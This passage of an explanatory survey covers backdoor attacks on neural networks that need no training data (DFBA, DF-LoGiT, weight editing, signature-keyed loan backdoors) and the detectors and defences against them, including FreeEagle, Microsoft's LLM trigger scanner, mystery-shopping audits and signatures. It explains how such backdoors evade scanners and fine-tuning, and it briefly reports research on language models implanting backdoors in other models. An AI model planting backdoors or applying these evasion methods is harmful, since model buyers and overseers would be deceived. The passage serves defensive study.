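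The census model is a better test of planting a backdoor with unrelated data, since data on forests has nothing to do with income, and clean accuracy didn't fall at all. But it is a weaker demonstration of the backdoor's effect, because the unaltered model already gave the chosen answer, "wealthy", slightly more than half the time. The backdoor would still help a loan applicant by making that answer nearly certain.

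Lv and colleagues compared their method with the 2018 attack on VGGFace, using the same kind of trigger and the same share of triggered examples. Its reported gains are small, with a success rate of 96.86% against 95.5% and an accuracy of 76.85% against 75.4%. It took 14 minutes against 5,231, but the two times come from different hardware. Lv and colleagues ran their method on a server with a modern graphics card, and took the older attack's times from the 2018 paper because they could not reproduce its published accuracy and success rate on that server. Much of the saving must still be real, because the older attack spent 5,000 of its minutes rebuilding faces, a step that the newer method doesn't have. It is impossible to say how much of the remaining difference is due to the hardware.

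The researchers also made the attack faster by discarding most of the substitute data. Large collections contain many examples that look alike and get similar scores, so a program can keep a varied selection and drop the rest. On three large models, cutting the data by 98% reduced the average time from 78 hours to under an hour and a half, and the trigger still worked every time. All of this ran on a single gaming graphics card, so an attacker who can download a model can probably afford to alter it.

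The attack was weaker when the trigger was small. On a model that sorts small pictures into ten categories, a plain patch covering less than 2% of the picture worked 52% of the time, while BadNets, which used the original data, succeeded 95% of the time. A pattern computed from the model itself closed most of the gap. When Lv and colleagues put three backdoors into the same model, the average success rate fell to 56%. The original data therefore still helps an attacker who wants a very discreet trigger or several separate ones, but it adds little for a single visible trigger.

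### Changing the weights directly

In fine-tuning, the attacker chooses examples and an objective, and a program works out the new weights. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) described an attacker who sets the weights by hand, but who still needs clean samples resembling the training data as a guide. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by Cao, Jia and colleagues, introduced DFBA, a method that uses no training data, no substitute data and no training.

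A neural network is made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. In the common type that Cao and colleagues study, the neuron passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. DFBA alters one neuron in every layer except the last. It changes the first so that its total is positive only when one region of the picture matches the trigger very closely. The altered neurons in later layers amplify this signal, which in the last layer raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer and lowers the others.

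For an ordinary picture, the switch outputs zero, and so does every backdoor neuron behind it. The rest of the network works as before, with one neuron fewer per layer, so DFBA needs no data to protect the model's accuracy. Lv and colleagues have to change many weights and then repair the damage, whereas the few changes Cao and colleagues make do little damage.

Cao and colleagues tested DFBA on handwritten digits, clothing, traffic signs and two collections of everyday objects, one of them ImageNet. The trigger worked on every test picture. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on everything except ImageNet, where two models lost 2.6 and 2.7 points. Cao and colleagues suspect that a harder task makes more use of each neuron, so the neurons they pick at random are more likely to matter. The attack by Lv and colleagues reduced accuracy less on ImageNet, though it was tried on models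 of different designs. DFBA is much faster. It altered a large ImageNet model in 0.07 seconds on a graphics card and in less than a second without one.

The speed of direct editing matters more when an attacker targets thousands of models than when they target one. Someone who broke into a model-sharing site would need weeks of computing to backdoor every model on it by fine-tuning. Editing the models directly would probably take less time than copying the files.

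### What Cao and colleagues prove

The abstract of *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* describes the backdoor as provably undetectable and unremovable by various defences "under mild assumptions". The proofs are short and establish a narrower result than that description might suggest.

They compare the backdoored model with a "pruned" one, which has no backdoor and is the original model with the same few neurons deleted. The main theorem is that the two models give exactly the same output for any picture that doesn't turn the switch on. This follows almost immediately from the design, because a neuron that sends zero has the same effect as a deleted one.

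Cao and colleagues derive three consequences. First, a check that examines only the model's outputs on pictures that leave the switch off must give the same result for the backdoored model as for the pruned one. Second, the same holds for a check that measures how the outputs respond to tiny changes in such pictures. Third, if a buyer fine-tunes the model on such pictures, the weights of the hijacked neurons stay exactly the same. Fine-tuning adjusts a weight according to its effect on the model's errors, and a chain of neurons that sends only zeros has no effect.

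Because of the last consequence, a buyer may be unable to remove a backdoor by training a bought model on its own customers' data. Cao and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on the entire original training set, which is more data than most buyers would have, and the backdoor's success rate remained high throughout.

The method depends on ordinary pictures leaving the switch off. Cao and colleagues first calculate the chance that a picture would turn it on by accident if every pixel took a random value independently of the others. For a small trigger, that chance is at most about three in a billion. But in real photographs neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and many pictures have plain corners, so the calculation provides little evidence about real data. Their tests with ordinary pictures provide much better evidence. The switch came on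 once in about 185,000 tests across ten combinations of model and dataset.

The theorem guarantees only that a checker will give the original and pruned models the same verdict, not that the pruned model will pass or be as accurate as the original. The ImageNet losses show that it may be less accurate. The theorem also doesn't apply to somebody who inspects the weights themselves, and Cao and colleagues suggest two checks of that kind. They built a variant that withstood both, but they acknowledge that it compromises the theoretical guarantees. They also list as a limitation that the strong guarantee assumes the attacker knows which defence the buyer will use.

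### Vision transformers and language models

DFBA relies on a feature of older image models, in which each early neuron responds to one small region of the picture. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and, in every layer, mix information from all the patches through a mechanism called attention. This mixing soon dilutes a signal from one patch. A vision transformer also bases its answer on a running summary of the whole picture, so a crude change to that summary harms ordinary predictions.

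*DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, February 2026) gets round this by editing weights already in the transformer, so that attention picks out the trigger and records its presence in one reserved place in the summary. Further edits stop the middle layers from overwriting that place. In the last layer, the recorded signal pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. The attacker can also make the backdoor require several signals together, which is why the method's full name includes "logic-gated".

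Shen and colleagues report a success rate near 100% with a negligible loss of accuracy, and say the edit takes milliseconds. Their standard for a data-free attack is stricter than the one Lv and colleagues used, since the attacker may not use substitute or synthetic data, fine-tune anything or add new parts to the model. Lv and colleagues' 2023 attack doesn't meet that standard. The distinction hardly matters for Bob, because he cannot stop Eve from downloading substitute data such as pictures of celebrities or records of forests. But Shen and colleagues' attack does show that his problem isn't limited to one kind of network.

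Models that produce text have also been backdoored without their original training data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, includes such attacks on models that write captions or answer questions about pictures. One of the methods, VLOOD, uses data unlike the model's training data, much as Lv and colleagues did. They had also altered a captioning model so that it gave pictures with the trigger a caption they chose.

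By November 2026 researchers were asking whether a language model could plant a backdoor itself. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) examines how language models implant selective backdoors in other models by editing their weights. It relates this to harmless weight editing, including a repair that changed 0.016% of a small language model's weights and stopped it from getting stuck in reasoning loops. People therefore have good reasons to develop better weight-editing tools, which attackers will also be able to use.

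*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tests whether a general-purpose language model can write a backdoor into another model's weights. The editor gets the weights but no examples from the task, and it cannot run the target model or calculate how changes to the weights would affect the output. The researchers test the result only after the editing is finished and give the editor no feedback. They compare five editors and use three kinds of target, including an image classifier and a language model. DFBA and DF-LoGiT took specialists to invent, so if a general-purpose model can do similar work on request, attackers no longer need that expertise.

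*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* warns that a backdoor planted by editing a language model's weights is not guaranteed to survive every later change to the model or work in every context. Users often compress language models, tune them and surround each message with their own instructions. A backdoor's behaviour is much easier to predict in an image classifier, because the classifier usually gets one picture and returns one answer.

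### How far the evidence reaches

All the experiments on faces and incomes used public data in place of private data. The people in VGGFace are mostly celebrities, and the census rows come from a standard research dataset. Researchers have little choice, because they need the real test data to find out whether the attack worked, and a bank or hospital would not normally supply it. The methods do not require public data, and in principle a model trained on private faces has the same kinds of weights as one trained on public ones. The results for faces therefore probably carry over well to private data. It is less clear that one census model with 14 columns represents a bank's systems, especially as many banks use collections of decision trees, which have no neurons to take over.

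The substitute data was often similar to the real training data. Lv and colleagues attacked a model trained on one set of captioned photographs by using another set. They also attacked a model that sorts small pictures into ten categories by using a related collection with 100 categories, after removing the duplicates. The strongest evidence that the training data isn't needed comes from two attacks with much less similar data, which used celebrity faces against an object recogniser and forest records against an income model. Both worked, so a developer shouldn't rely on attackers being unable to find data that is similar enough to use.

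Eve would also have to estimate her backdoor's success rate from her substitute data, whereas the researchers could measure it on the original test data. The two rates were usually close. For the face model, the trigger worked on 99.5% of the substitute pictures and 100% of the real ones. But for the small plain patch, it worked on 74% of the substitutes and only 52% of the real data. Eve might therefore publish a backdoor that works only about half the time and not find out until she tries to use it.

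All of these attacks require the model's weights, so they cannot be used on a model that stays on its developer's server or in a secure research environment unless an insider or intruder gains access to the file. The attacker also needs a way to get the altered copy to a victim, which the researchers mostly assumed. For security and ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues did not upload their altered models to the site that hosted the originals, so they did not learn whether anyone would have downloaded them.

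To use the backdoor, an attacker must present the trigger to the model. In the image experiments, researchers added the trigger with software, which copies it exactly. An intruder at a face-recognition lock has to hold or wear it in front of a camera, and the angle, the light and the camera's own processing will change how it appears. Liu and colleagues put their trigger on a roadside billboard for the driving model, but only in a simulator. DFBA may have particular trouble with physical triggers. Its switch responds only to a very close match, which keeps it off for ordinary pictures, but a photograph of a printed pattern may not match closely enough. A number typed into a form reaches the model unchanged, so the table of incomes may be the easiest of these targets to exploit.

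Some attacks need no trigger. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) describes a data-free method that extends one of the model's existing categories to include specific inputs the attacker chooses. It estimates which weights matter most to the model's normal performance and protects them while training the model to accept the new inputs. In tests on three datasets, the attack had a high success rate and preserved performance on ordinary inputs. It did even better with auxiliary data and inputs reconstructed from the model. Eve could use this attack on Alice's lock to have her own face accepted as somebody else's, without carrying or wearing anything a guard might notice.

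## Scanners that look for backdoors without the training data

Alice, the buyer in the face-recognition example, has the model's weights and perhaps 20 labelled photographs that Bob published as a demonstration. Her simplest check is to run the photographs through the model and compare its accuracy with the figure Bob advertised. The backdoor that Lv and colleagues put into a face model lowered its accuracy by 1.86 percentage points. On average, the original model would get 4.2 of the 20 photographs wrong and the altered copy 4.6. Chance alone often moves the count by two in either direction, so Alice could not tell from this check whether the model has a backdoor.

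She could detect the drop with enough photographs. Suppose she knows that the original model's accuracy is exactly 79.08% and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 77.22%. She also wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over an unaltered model. The usual formula for the number of photographs is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is 0.7908, p₁ is 0.7722, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 3,800 photographs. They would have to show people the model can name and be labelled with the correct names, which is very close to the data Bob kept back.

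Even then, Alice would know only that her copy was slightly less accurate than advertised. Compressing a model can also make it slightly less accurate. None of her 3,800 photographs would contain the trigger. The backdoor that Lv and colleagues put into a census model didn't lower its accuracy at all, so that model would have passed an accuracy test of any size.

### Older detectors and the data they need

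Neural Cleanse, a 2019 detector that researchers still use for comparison, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Making a clean model classify every picture as a ship normally requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor for that class. For each class, the program therefore takes a set of ordinary pictures and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put all of them in that class. If nine classes need large patches and the tenth needs a tiny one, the tiny one is probably a trigger. The program calculates an anomaly index, which measures how far a patch's size is from the median, and treats anything above 2 as a backdoor.

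The search needs ordinary pictures because the patch must change answers the model would otherwise get right. The model's answers on random noise are arbitrary, so a patch that changes them is weaker evidence of a backdoor. Lv and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the real test pictures for a model that sorts small images into ten classes. It found their backdoor when the trigger covered 1.6% or 3.5% of the picture, but missed triggers that covered 6.25% or more. The 1.6% trigger worked only about half the time and the 6.25% trigger nearly always, so the detector missed the more dangerous backdoor. It did better on a model with 100 classes, where it also caught the 6.25% trigger. It might therefore work well on a face model with thousands of classes, but the researchers did not test one.

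MNTD's developers trained many clean and backdoored models, then trained a second program to tell them apart. Lv and colleagues ran the published version on 256 models, all with their data-free backdoor, and it flagged 43.75% of them. They suggest that a backdoor planted with unrelated pictures leaves different traces from the ones MNTD had learned to recognise. They did not include clean models, so the test did not measure false alarms.

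Februus is meant to make a backdoored model safe to use. It finds the part of each incoming picture that most influenced the model's answer, cuts it out and fills the gap with generated detail. This reduced the attack success rate from 99.25% to 43.13%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.97% to 46.61%, which few buyers would accept. The program often cut out the wrong part and filled the gaps poorly.

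Another detector, ABS, looks for single neurons that can push the model towards one answer whatever the picture shows. It flagged the class that Lv and colleagues had targeted, but also two clean classes. The triggers it constructed for those two worked on 93% and almost 100% of pictures, although nobody had planted them. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, their report on a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They call these weaknesses "natural" Trojans. A model can develop one by learning a shortcut from its training data, for example by associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit a natural Trojan too, so the alarm points to a real weakness, but a buyer can't conclude from it that somebody tampered with the model.

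### FreeEagle

In *FREEEAGLE* (2023), Fu, Zhang and colleagues set out to build a detector that needs no pictures. The team, led from Zhejiang University, intended it for the staff of a model-sharing site, who receive models without test data and cannot easily find substitute data for a classifier of rare diseases, for example.

FreeEagle divides the network in two. The early layers turn a picture into features, numbers that describe things like shapes and textures, and the later layers turn the features into an answer. In a backdoored model, the later layers have to give the trigger's features priority over the ordinary ones. Fu and colleagues reasoned that this should slightly raise the scores of the attacker's chosen class even when the trigger is absent.

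To test for this, the detector invents features for each class. It starts with random numbers at the point where the network divides and adjusts them until the later layers classify them as that class with high confidence. It then records the small scores that the other classes receive. If the attacker's class is "ship", then "ship" may score higher than the other remaining classes on the features invented for "cat", "truck" and "frog". The difference can be as small as 0.01 against 0.00001, but it is measurable because the invented features are much more consistent than real pictures.

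For each class, the program averages the scores it received from the other classes' features. It then calculates how far the highest average stands out:

M = (highest average − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the averages. In one example with ten classes, M was 0.96 for a clean model, 3.68 for one backdoored model and 0.40 for another. Some classes, such as cats and dogs, are naturally alike and raise each other's scores. A weak backdoor can add a second high average beside a natural one, so neither stands out. FreeEagle therefore flags a model as suspicious if its M is far above or far below the usual value for clean models.

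Fu and colleagues trained thousands of clean and backdoored models on traffic signs, handwritten digits and two collections of everyday pictures. Some of their backdoors worked on any picture with the trigger. Others worked only on pictures from certain classes, which would suit an attacker who wanted a face-recognition backdoor for his own use only. These are the detection rates for traffic signs, with at most 5% false alarms:

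| Trigger | Pictures it works on | FreeEagle | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Any | 99% | 100% |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | Any | 99% | 100% |
| Photo filter | Any | 100% | 51% |
| Small patch | Certain classes | 89% | 21% |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | Certain classes | 76% | 33% |
| Photo filter | Certain classes | 84% | 4% |

FreeEagle detected simple backdoors about as well as Neural Cleanse and the rest much better, even though only Neural Cleanse had real pictures to work with. This is because FreeEagle examines each pair of classes and does not depend on what the trigger looks like. It took under 20 minutes per model on average, compared with ten hours for Neural Cleanse on the traffic-sign models. At roughly 20 seconds per class, FreeEagle would take about 15 hours to scan a face model that recognizes 2,622 people.

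These rates are too optimistic for a buyer, because the researchers set a separate alarm threshold for each row of the table and a buyer doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect. With one threshold for all the models and attacks together, FreeEagle found 65% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. The best of the detectors that used real data found 33%, and DF-TND, an earlier data-free detector that starts from noise, found 11%.

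A false-alarm rate of 4% is a serious problem for a site with many models. Suppose the site scans 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. FreeEagle would catch 65 of the 100 backdoored models and flag about 4,000 clean ones, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. The site could use FreeEagle to decide which models to examine further, but not which to remove.

FreeEagle also depends on data indirectly. Fu and colleagues chose its threshold using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored, and training those models requires data. They planted all their backdoors by poisoning, and MNTD's results show that a detector may do worse on backdoors made with unrelated data.

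The method is weakest when there are few classes, such as the two in a loan model that outputs "approve" or "refuse", because it needs enough averages for one to stand out. Fu and colleagues suggest a simpler measure for such models but leave it to future work. They also note that a buyer needs less data when there are few classes. ABS needs only one labelled example per class, and most people could find one approved and one refused loan application. But ABS found only 21% of the backdoors in Fu and colleagues' overall test.

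They also tested the detector against attackers who knew how it worked. The most successful attacker reduced detection to 44% on traffic signs, but the backdoor in that case worked only about 5% of the time.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Searching for a trigger is far harder in a language model. Neural Cleanse runs one search for each possible answer, but a language model can write any text, so it has too many possible answers to search one by one. The trigger can also be any text. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows over 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. A program also can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that language models had made the traditional detection methods obsolete.

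Less than two weeks later, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner that avoids most of the search. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, noticed that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. The model saw the same formatting just before each poisoned message in training, so it often reproduces one. The scanner does this with 510 different settings to get a variety of text.
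2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the text, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary questions and scores how much each piece affects the model like a trigger.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions. If one of them changes the model's answers drastically, the scanner reports a backdoor.

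The score in the third step combines three measurements:

score = γA + δE + ζD

A measures attention, which determines how much each token influences the way the model processes the others. When a real trigger comes first, the tokens in the rest of the question attend to it only weakly, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. E is the entropy of the reply, which is high when many next words are plausible and close to zero when one word is almost certain, as happens when a trigger makes the model repeat a fixed sentence. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal reply. All three fall when the candidate is a trigger, so the scanner looks for the lowest scores. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts.

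Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

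Some of the misses may be less serious than they appear. The scanner missed five models with a hostile sentence. In three of them, its top candidate was a fragment of that sentence, but the scanner passed the model because the fragment didn't work as a trigger. A person who read the memorised text would probably have become suspicious.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because language models often react to approximate versions of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. This makes a backdoor easier to find, but also means that blocking one known trigger won't make the model safe.

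Memorisation threatens the privacy of people in the training set, but it also helps the defender find backdoors. The text that the scanner extracts includes ordinary training examples, so a buyer who scanned a language model trained on clinical notes might read patients' notes. A hospital could avoid this by having staff run the scan in a secure research environment before releasing the model. If the developer has trained the model to limit memorisation, the scanner may extract less of the text it needs to find a backdoor.

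The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to insert the backdoors contained the trigger, so the models had many poisoned examples to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned its backdoor from such examples. If an attacker edited the weights directly, as in some of the attacks described earlier, the model would have no poisoned examples to reproduce.

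The scanner also looks for a fixed piece of text, which not every backdoor has. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, or to fine-tuning of the model.

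Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner requires the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The company has not tested the scanner on models that also handle images and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Mystery shopping

Unlike Alice, a hospital that sends its records to a contractor for training has the data, but it doesn't know whether the contractor will add a backdoor. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, propose that a consumer-protection authority test such companies by posing as a customer. The authority orders a model, supplies the training data and instructions, and checks the model it receives.

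Training involves random choices, so two clean models trained on the same data end up with different weights. The authority therefore can't just train the same model itself and look for differences; it needs to know how much clean models differ from each other. It trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones on its own computers and runs them all on the same set of pictures. Each model's score is its median distance from the clean models, based on the raw values they output for each possible answer. The authority chooses the cut-off that best separates its own clean and backdoored models, then applies it to the model it ordered.

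The mystery-shopping method was tested on "semantic" backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural kind of picture rather than an added patch. For example, the researchers made a model classify fruit and vegetables as horses. Detectors like Neural Cleanse look for a small patch, which these backdoors don't have. The mystery-shopping method identified all 28 models correctly on two collections of everyday pictures, provided the order specified adversarial training, in which the model also learns from deliberately distorted pictures. One of the older detectors did no better than chance on most of the same models.

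Backdoors were harder to detect in face recognition models. Berta and colleagues trained models to recognise 100 people and compared them using five kinds of test picture. With the best kind, the method classified 24 of the 28 models correctly. With the kind they recommend overall, pictures generated from the suspect model itself, it classified only 15 correctly, which is about what guessing would achieve. They did not use adversarial training for the face models, which may explain the poor result. The authority could use its own reference models to decide which kind of picture to use, but choosing the best of five kinds on so few models makes the method look better than it is.

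The researchers also tested the method against companies that knew about it and trained their models to evade it. On a mixture of these models and ordinary backdoored ones, the method was right about 84% of the time with 28 reference models, and only 86% with 180.

The reference models make the test about a hundred times as expensive as training one model, but the authority can reuse them as long as companies don't recognise the order, since a company that does can deliver a clean model. A company that cuts training short to save money may fail the test without having planted a backdoor, though its customers would probably want to know about the shortened training too.

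Berta and colleagues say the method does not work for services built on a company's private data, because the authority could not train the reference models. It therefore can't help Alice with Bob's face model. A hospital could use it to test a contractor with public pictures before handing over any records, but a pass would show only that the contractor had behaved honestly on that order.

### Repairing a model without the data

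A buyer who suspects a backdoor may want to remove it and keep the model. One method, Neural Cleanse, adds the trigger it has reconstructed to ordinary pictures and trains the model further to give the correct answers despite the trigger. This requires ordinary pictures and a correctly reconstructed trigger.

Pruning, or deleting neurons, doesn't require the trigger. One approach deletes the neurons that contribute least to the model's normal work, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle. Finding those neurons requires running ordinary inputs through the model, and accuracy can suffer because some neurons serve both the backdoor and the model's normal work. A later method, adversarial neuron pruning, needs only a small set of labelled examples. Alice's 20 photographs might be a start, but they would cover less than 1% of the people her model can identify.

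Distillation can work without any of the original data. The buyer trains a new model, the student, to copy the answers of the suspect model, the teacher, on generated or unrelated pictures. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) tested this with ten kinds of backdoor and found that the student can inherit them, even though it starts with fresh weights and even when it trains on unrelated pictures that do not contain the trigger.

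This is less surprising given the attack by Lv and colleagues, which preserved a model's accuracy by matching its scores on unrelated pictures. A student that matches the scores of a backdoored teacher may pick up the backdoor in the same way. The 2023 study proposes a defence that tries to keep suspicious examples away from the teacher during distillation, then searches the student for any backdoor it has learned and trains the student to forget it.

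A clean teacher doesn't guarantee a clean student either. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) altered pictures so that a clean teacher gave the attacker's chosen answer, and added the trigger to them. The student learned to associate the trigger with that answer, while the teacher remained clean. A buyer who collects substitute pictures from the web to repair a model therefore has to trust whoever supplied them.

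Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved. The methods in their programme reduced the threat, but a defender could not be sure that nothing remained. Getting a clean copy of the model, if one exists, is much safer than repairing a suspect one.

### Checksums and signatures

Alice can use a checksum to find out whether she has Bob's original, without examining the model's behaviour. A checksum is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, and with a modern method nobody knows how to make an altered file that produces the same one. Bob can publish the checksum when he releases the model, and Alice can calculate it from her copy and compare the two. This takes seconds or minutes, needs no test data and works equally well for loan, face and language models.

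She has to get the checksum from somewhere Eve can't alter. If Eve controls the download page, she can replace the checksum along with the model. A digital signature solves this. Bob signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which Bob can publish on his own website. Eve can't sign her version as Bob unless she steals his secret key.

This would have stopped the attack in which Eve alters the model between Bob and Alice, even if no scanner could find her backdoor. It is a better defence against that attack than FreeEagle, which misses a third of backdoors and raises false alarms. But it works only if Bob signs the model and Alice checks the signature. It is also less useful when Alice wants a version that somebody else has compressed, because compression changes the file and Bob's signature no longer matches. Whoever compressed it can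 sign the new file, but Alice then has to trust them too, or compress Bob's original herself.

A signature cannot protect her from Bob, because it would still be valid if he had planted a backdoor himself or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Microsoft similarly distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, from a backdoor that the model has learned. A developer can also sign a record of the data and software it used, and Reese and colleagues recommend checking where both the data and the model came from. An outsider could test such a record by repeating the training if the data is public, but would need the developer to grant access if the data comes from patients or banks.

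## A bank's loan model, and backdoors in credit and fraud data

A bank that lacks the staff to build a loan model may hire an outside company to train one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to ask whether any inspection of the finished model could rule out a backdoor. In the example, a company called Snoogle trains a model that uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to decide whether to approve a loan. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But Snoogle can use a secret key to alter a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Snoogle sells these changes to borrowers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

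Most backdoors described so far respond to one fixed trigger, which a scanner can try to reconstruct, but Snoogle can make a different trigger for every borrower.

### A signature as the trigger

Snoogle's trigger is a digital signature, made with a secret key and checked with a public one, like the signature Bob could put on his model file. Snoogle treats the application fields that matter, such as income and age, as the message, and uses details that hardly affect the decision to hold the signature. It builds a signature checker into the network, next to the ordinary loan model. If the checker finds a valid signature, it overrides the model and approves the loan. Otherwise the model decides as usual.

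The chance that an honest application contains a valid signature is negligible. To help a borrower called Carol, Snoogle signs her details with its secret key and writes the signature into the unimportant digits. That signature would not work for Dave, whose details are different. Even someone who collected thousands of doctored applications could not produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

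The method needs a working model but none of its training data, so Eve could also use it on a model she had downloaded. Fine-tuning may not help the buyer. The researchers prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers as the original and does not change under the usual training method. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a network might become suspicious when the training had no effect.

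A short loan form may not have room for the trigger. One widely used type of signature is 512 bits long, and the last two digits of a loan amount can hold fewer than seven bits, so Snoogle would need 78 such pairs of digits. A small colour photograph has room for many signatures in very small changes to its pixels, and a credit file with hundreds of columns might have room for one. Snoogle could use a shorter secret code, but it would be easier for others to guess.

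### Undetectable to whom?

Goldwasser and colleagues define "undetectable" separately for each kind of access. With black-box access, the signature backdoor is undetectable because no efficient program can find an application on which the altered and original models disagree. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

An inspector who has the model's weights still can't make a trigger, because the checker contains only the public key. But the inspector might notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

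White-box undetectability is a much stronger property. The inspector gets every weight and all the training data, and still no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which computes

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application, written as a list of numbers. The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A positive total means "approve" and a negative total means "refuse".

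Snoogle draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but depends on a secret list of numbers, k. Each product gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half, so adding k to an application moves each cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. The total changes sign too, and a refusal becomes an approval. Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers and can run the rest of the training exactly as the bank asked.

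This trigger is easier to steal than a signature. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the first from the second to get k, then use it on any other application. Eve can't add this backdoor to Bob's finished model, because she has to choose the random numbers before he trains it.

The white-box proof is also limited to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes ordinary pre-trained models, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the attack for a model in this range with standard scientific software, and their statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one.

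A more basic weakness is that Snoogle's key may not give it any special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. The paper describes a different backdoor, for deeper networks, whose key does give its owner an advantage. With it, the owner can make the model give nearly the same output for two very different inputs. The altered model is statistically so close to a clean one that an inspector could hardly tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. This backdoor works only if the first layer consists of fixed random weights and the later layers meet strict mathematical conditions.

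### The assumptions, and the AI results of 2026

The 2022 proofs assume that certain problems are hard to solve. The signature backdoor needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. The Fourier backdoor depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a short route between two points is easy on a flat grid but seems to be extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. A similar backdoor for another simple network depends on it being hard to find a faint pattern hidden in noisy data.

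In November 2026, Anthropic's AI found a new attack on problems in structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient. The attack requires a quantum computer. The Fourier proof relies on arbitrary lattices without that pattern. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and its other results strengthened the case for relying on them. The assumption behind the Fourier backdoor therefore seems slightly safer. Even against structured lattices, the attack is far from practical. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break the weakest of the new encryption standards.

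CIRG also mentions attacks that came out of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Those attacks also concern structured lattices and are only slightly faster than exponential. The refutation doesn't rule out one-way functions, because the time needed to reverse them only has to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length, and it can do that while growing more slowly than an exponential.

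If somebody broke these assumptions, the bank would benefit in one way, because the proofs that the backdoors are undetectable would no longer hold.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

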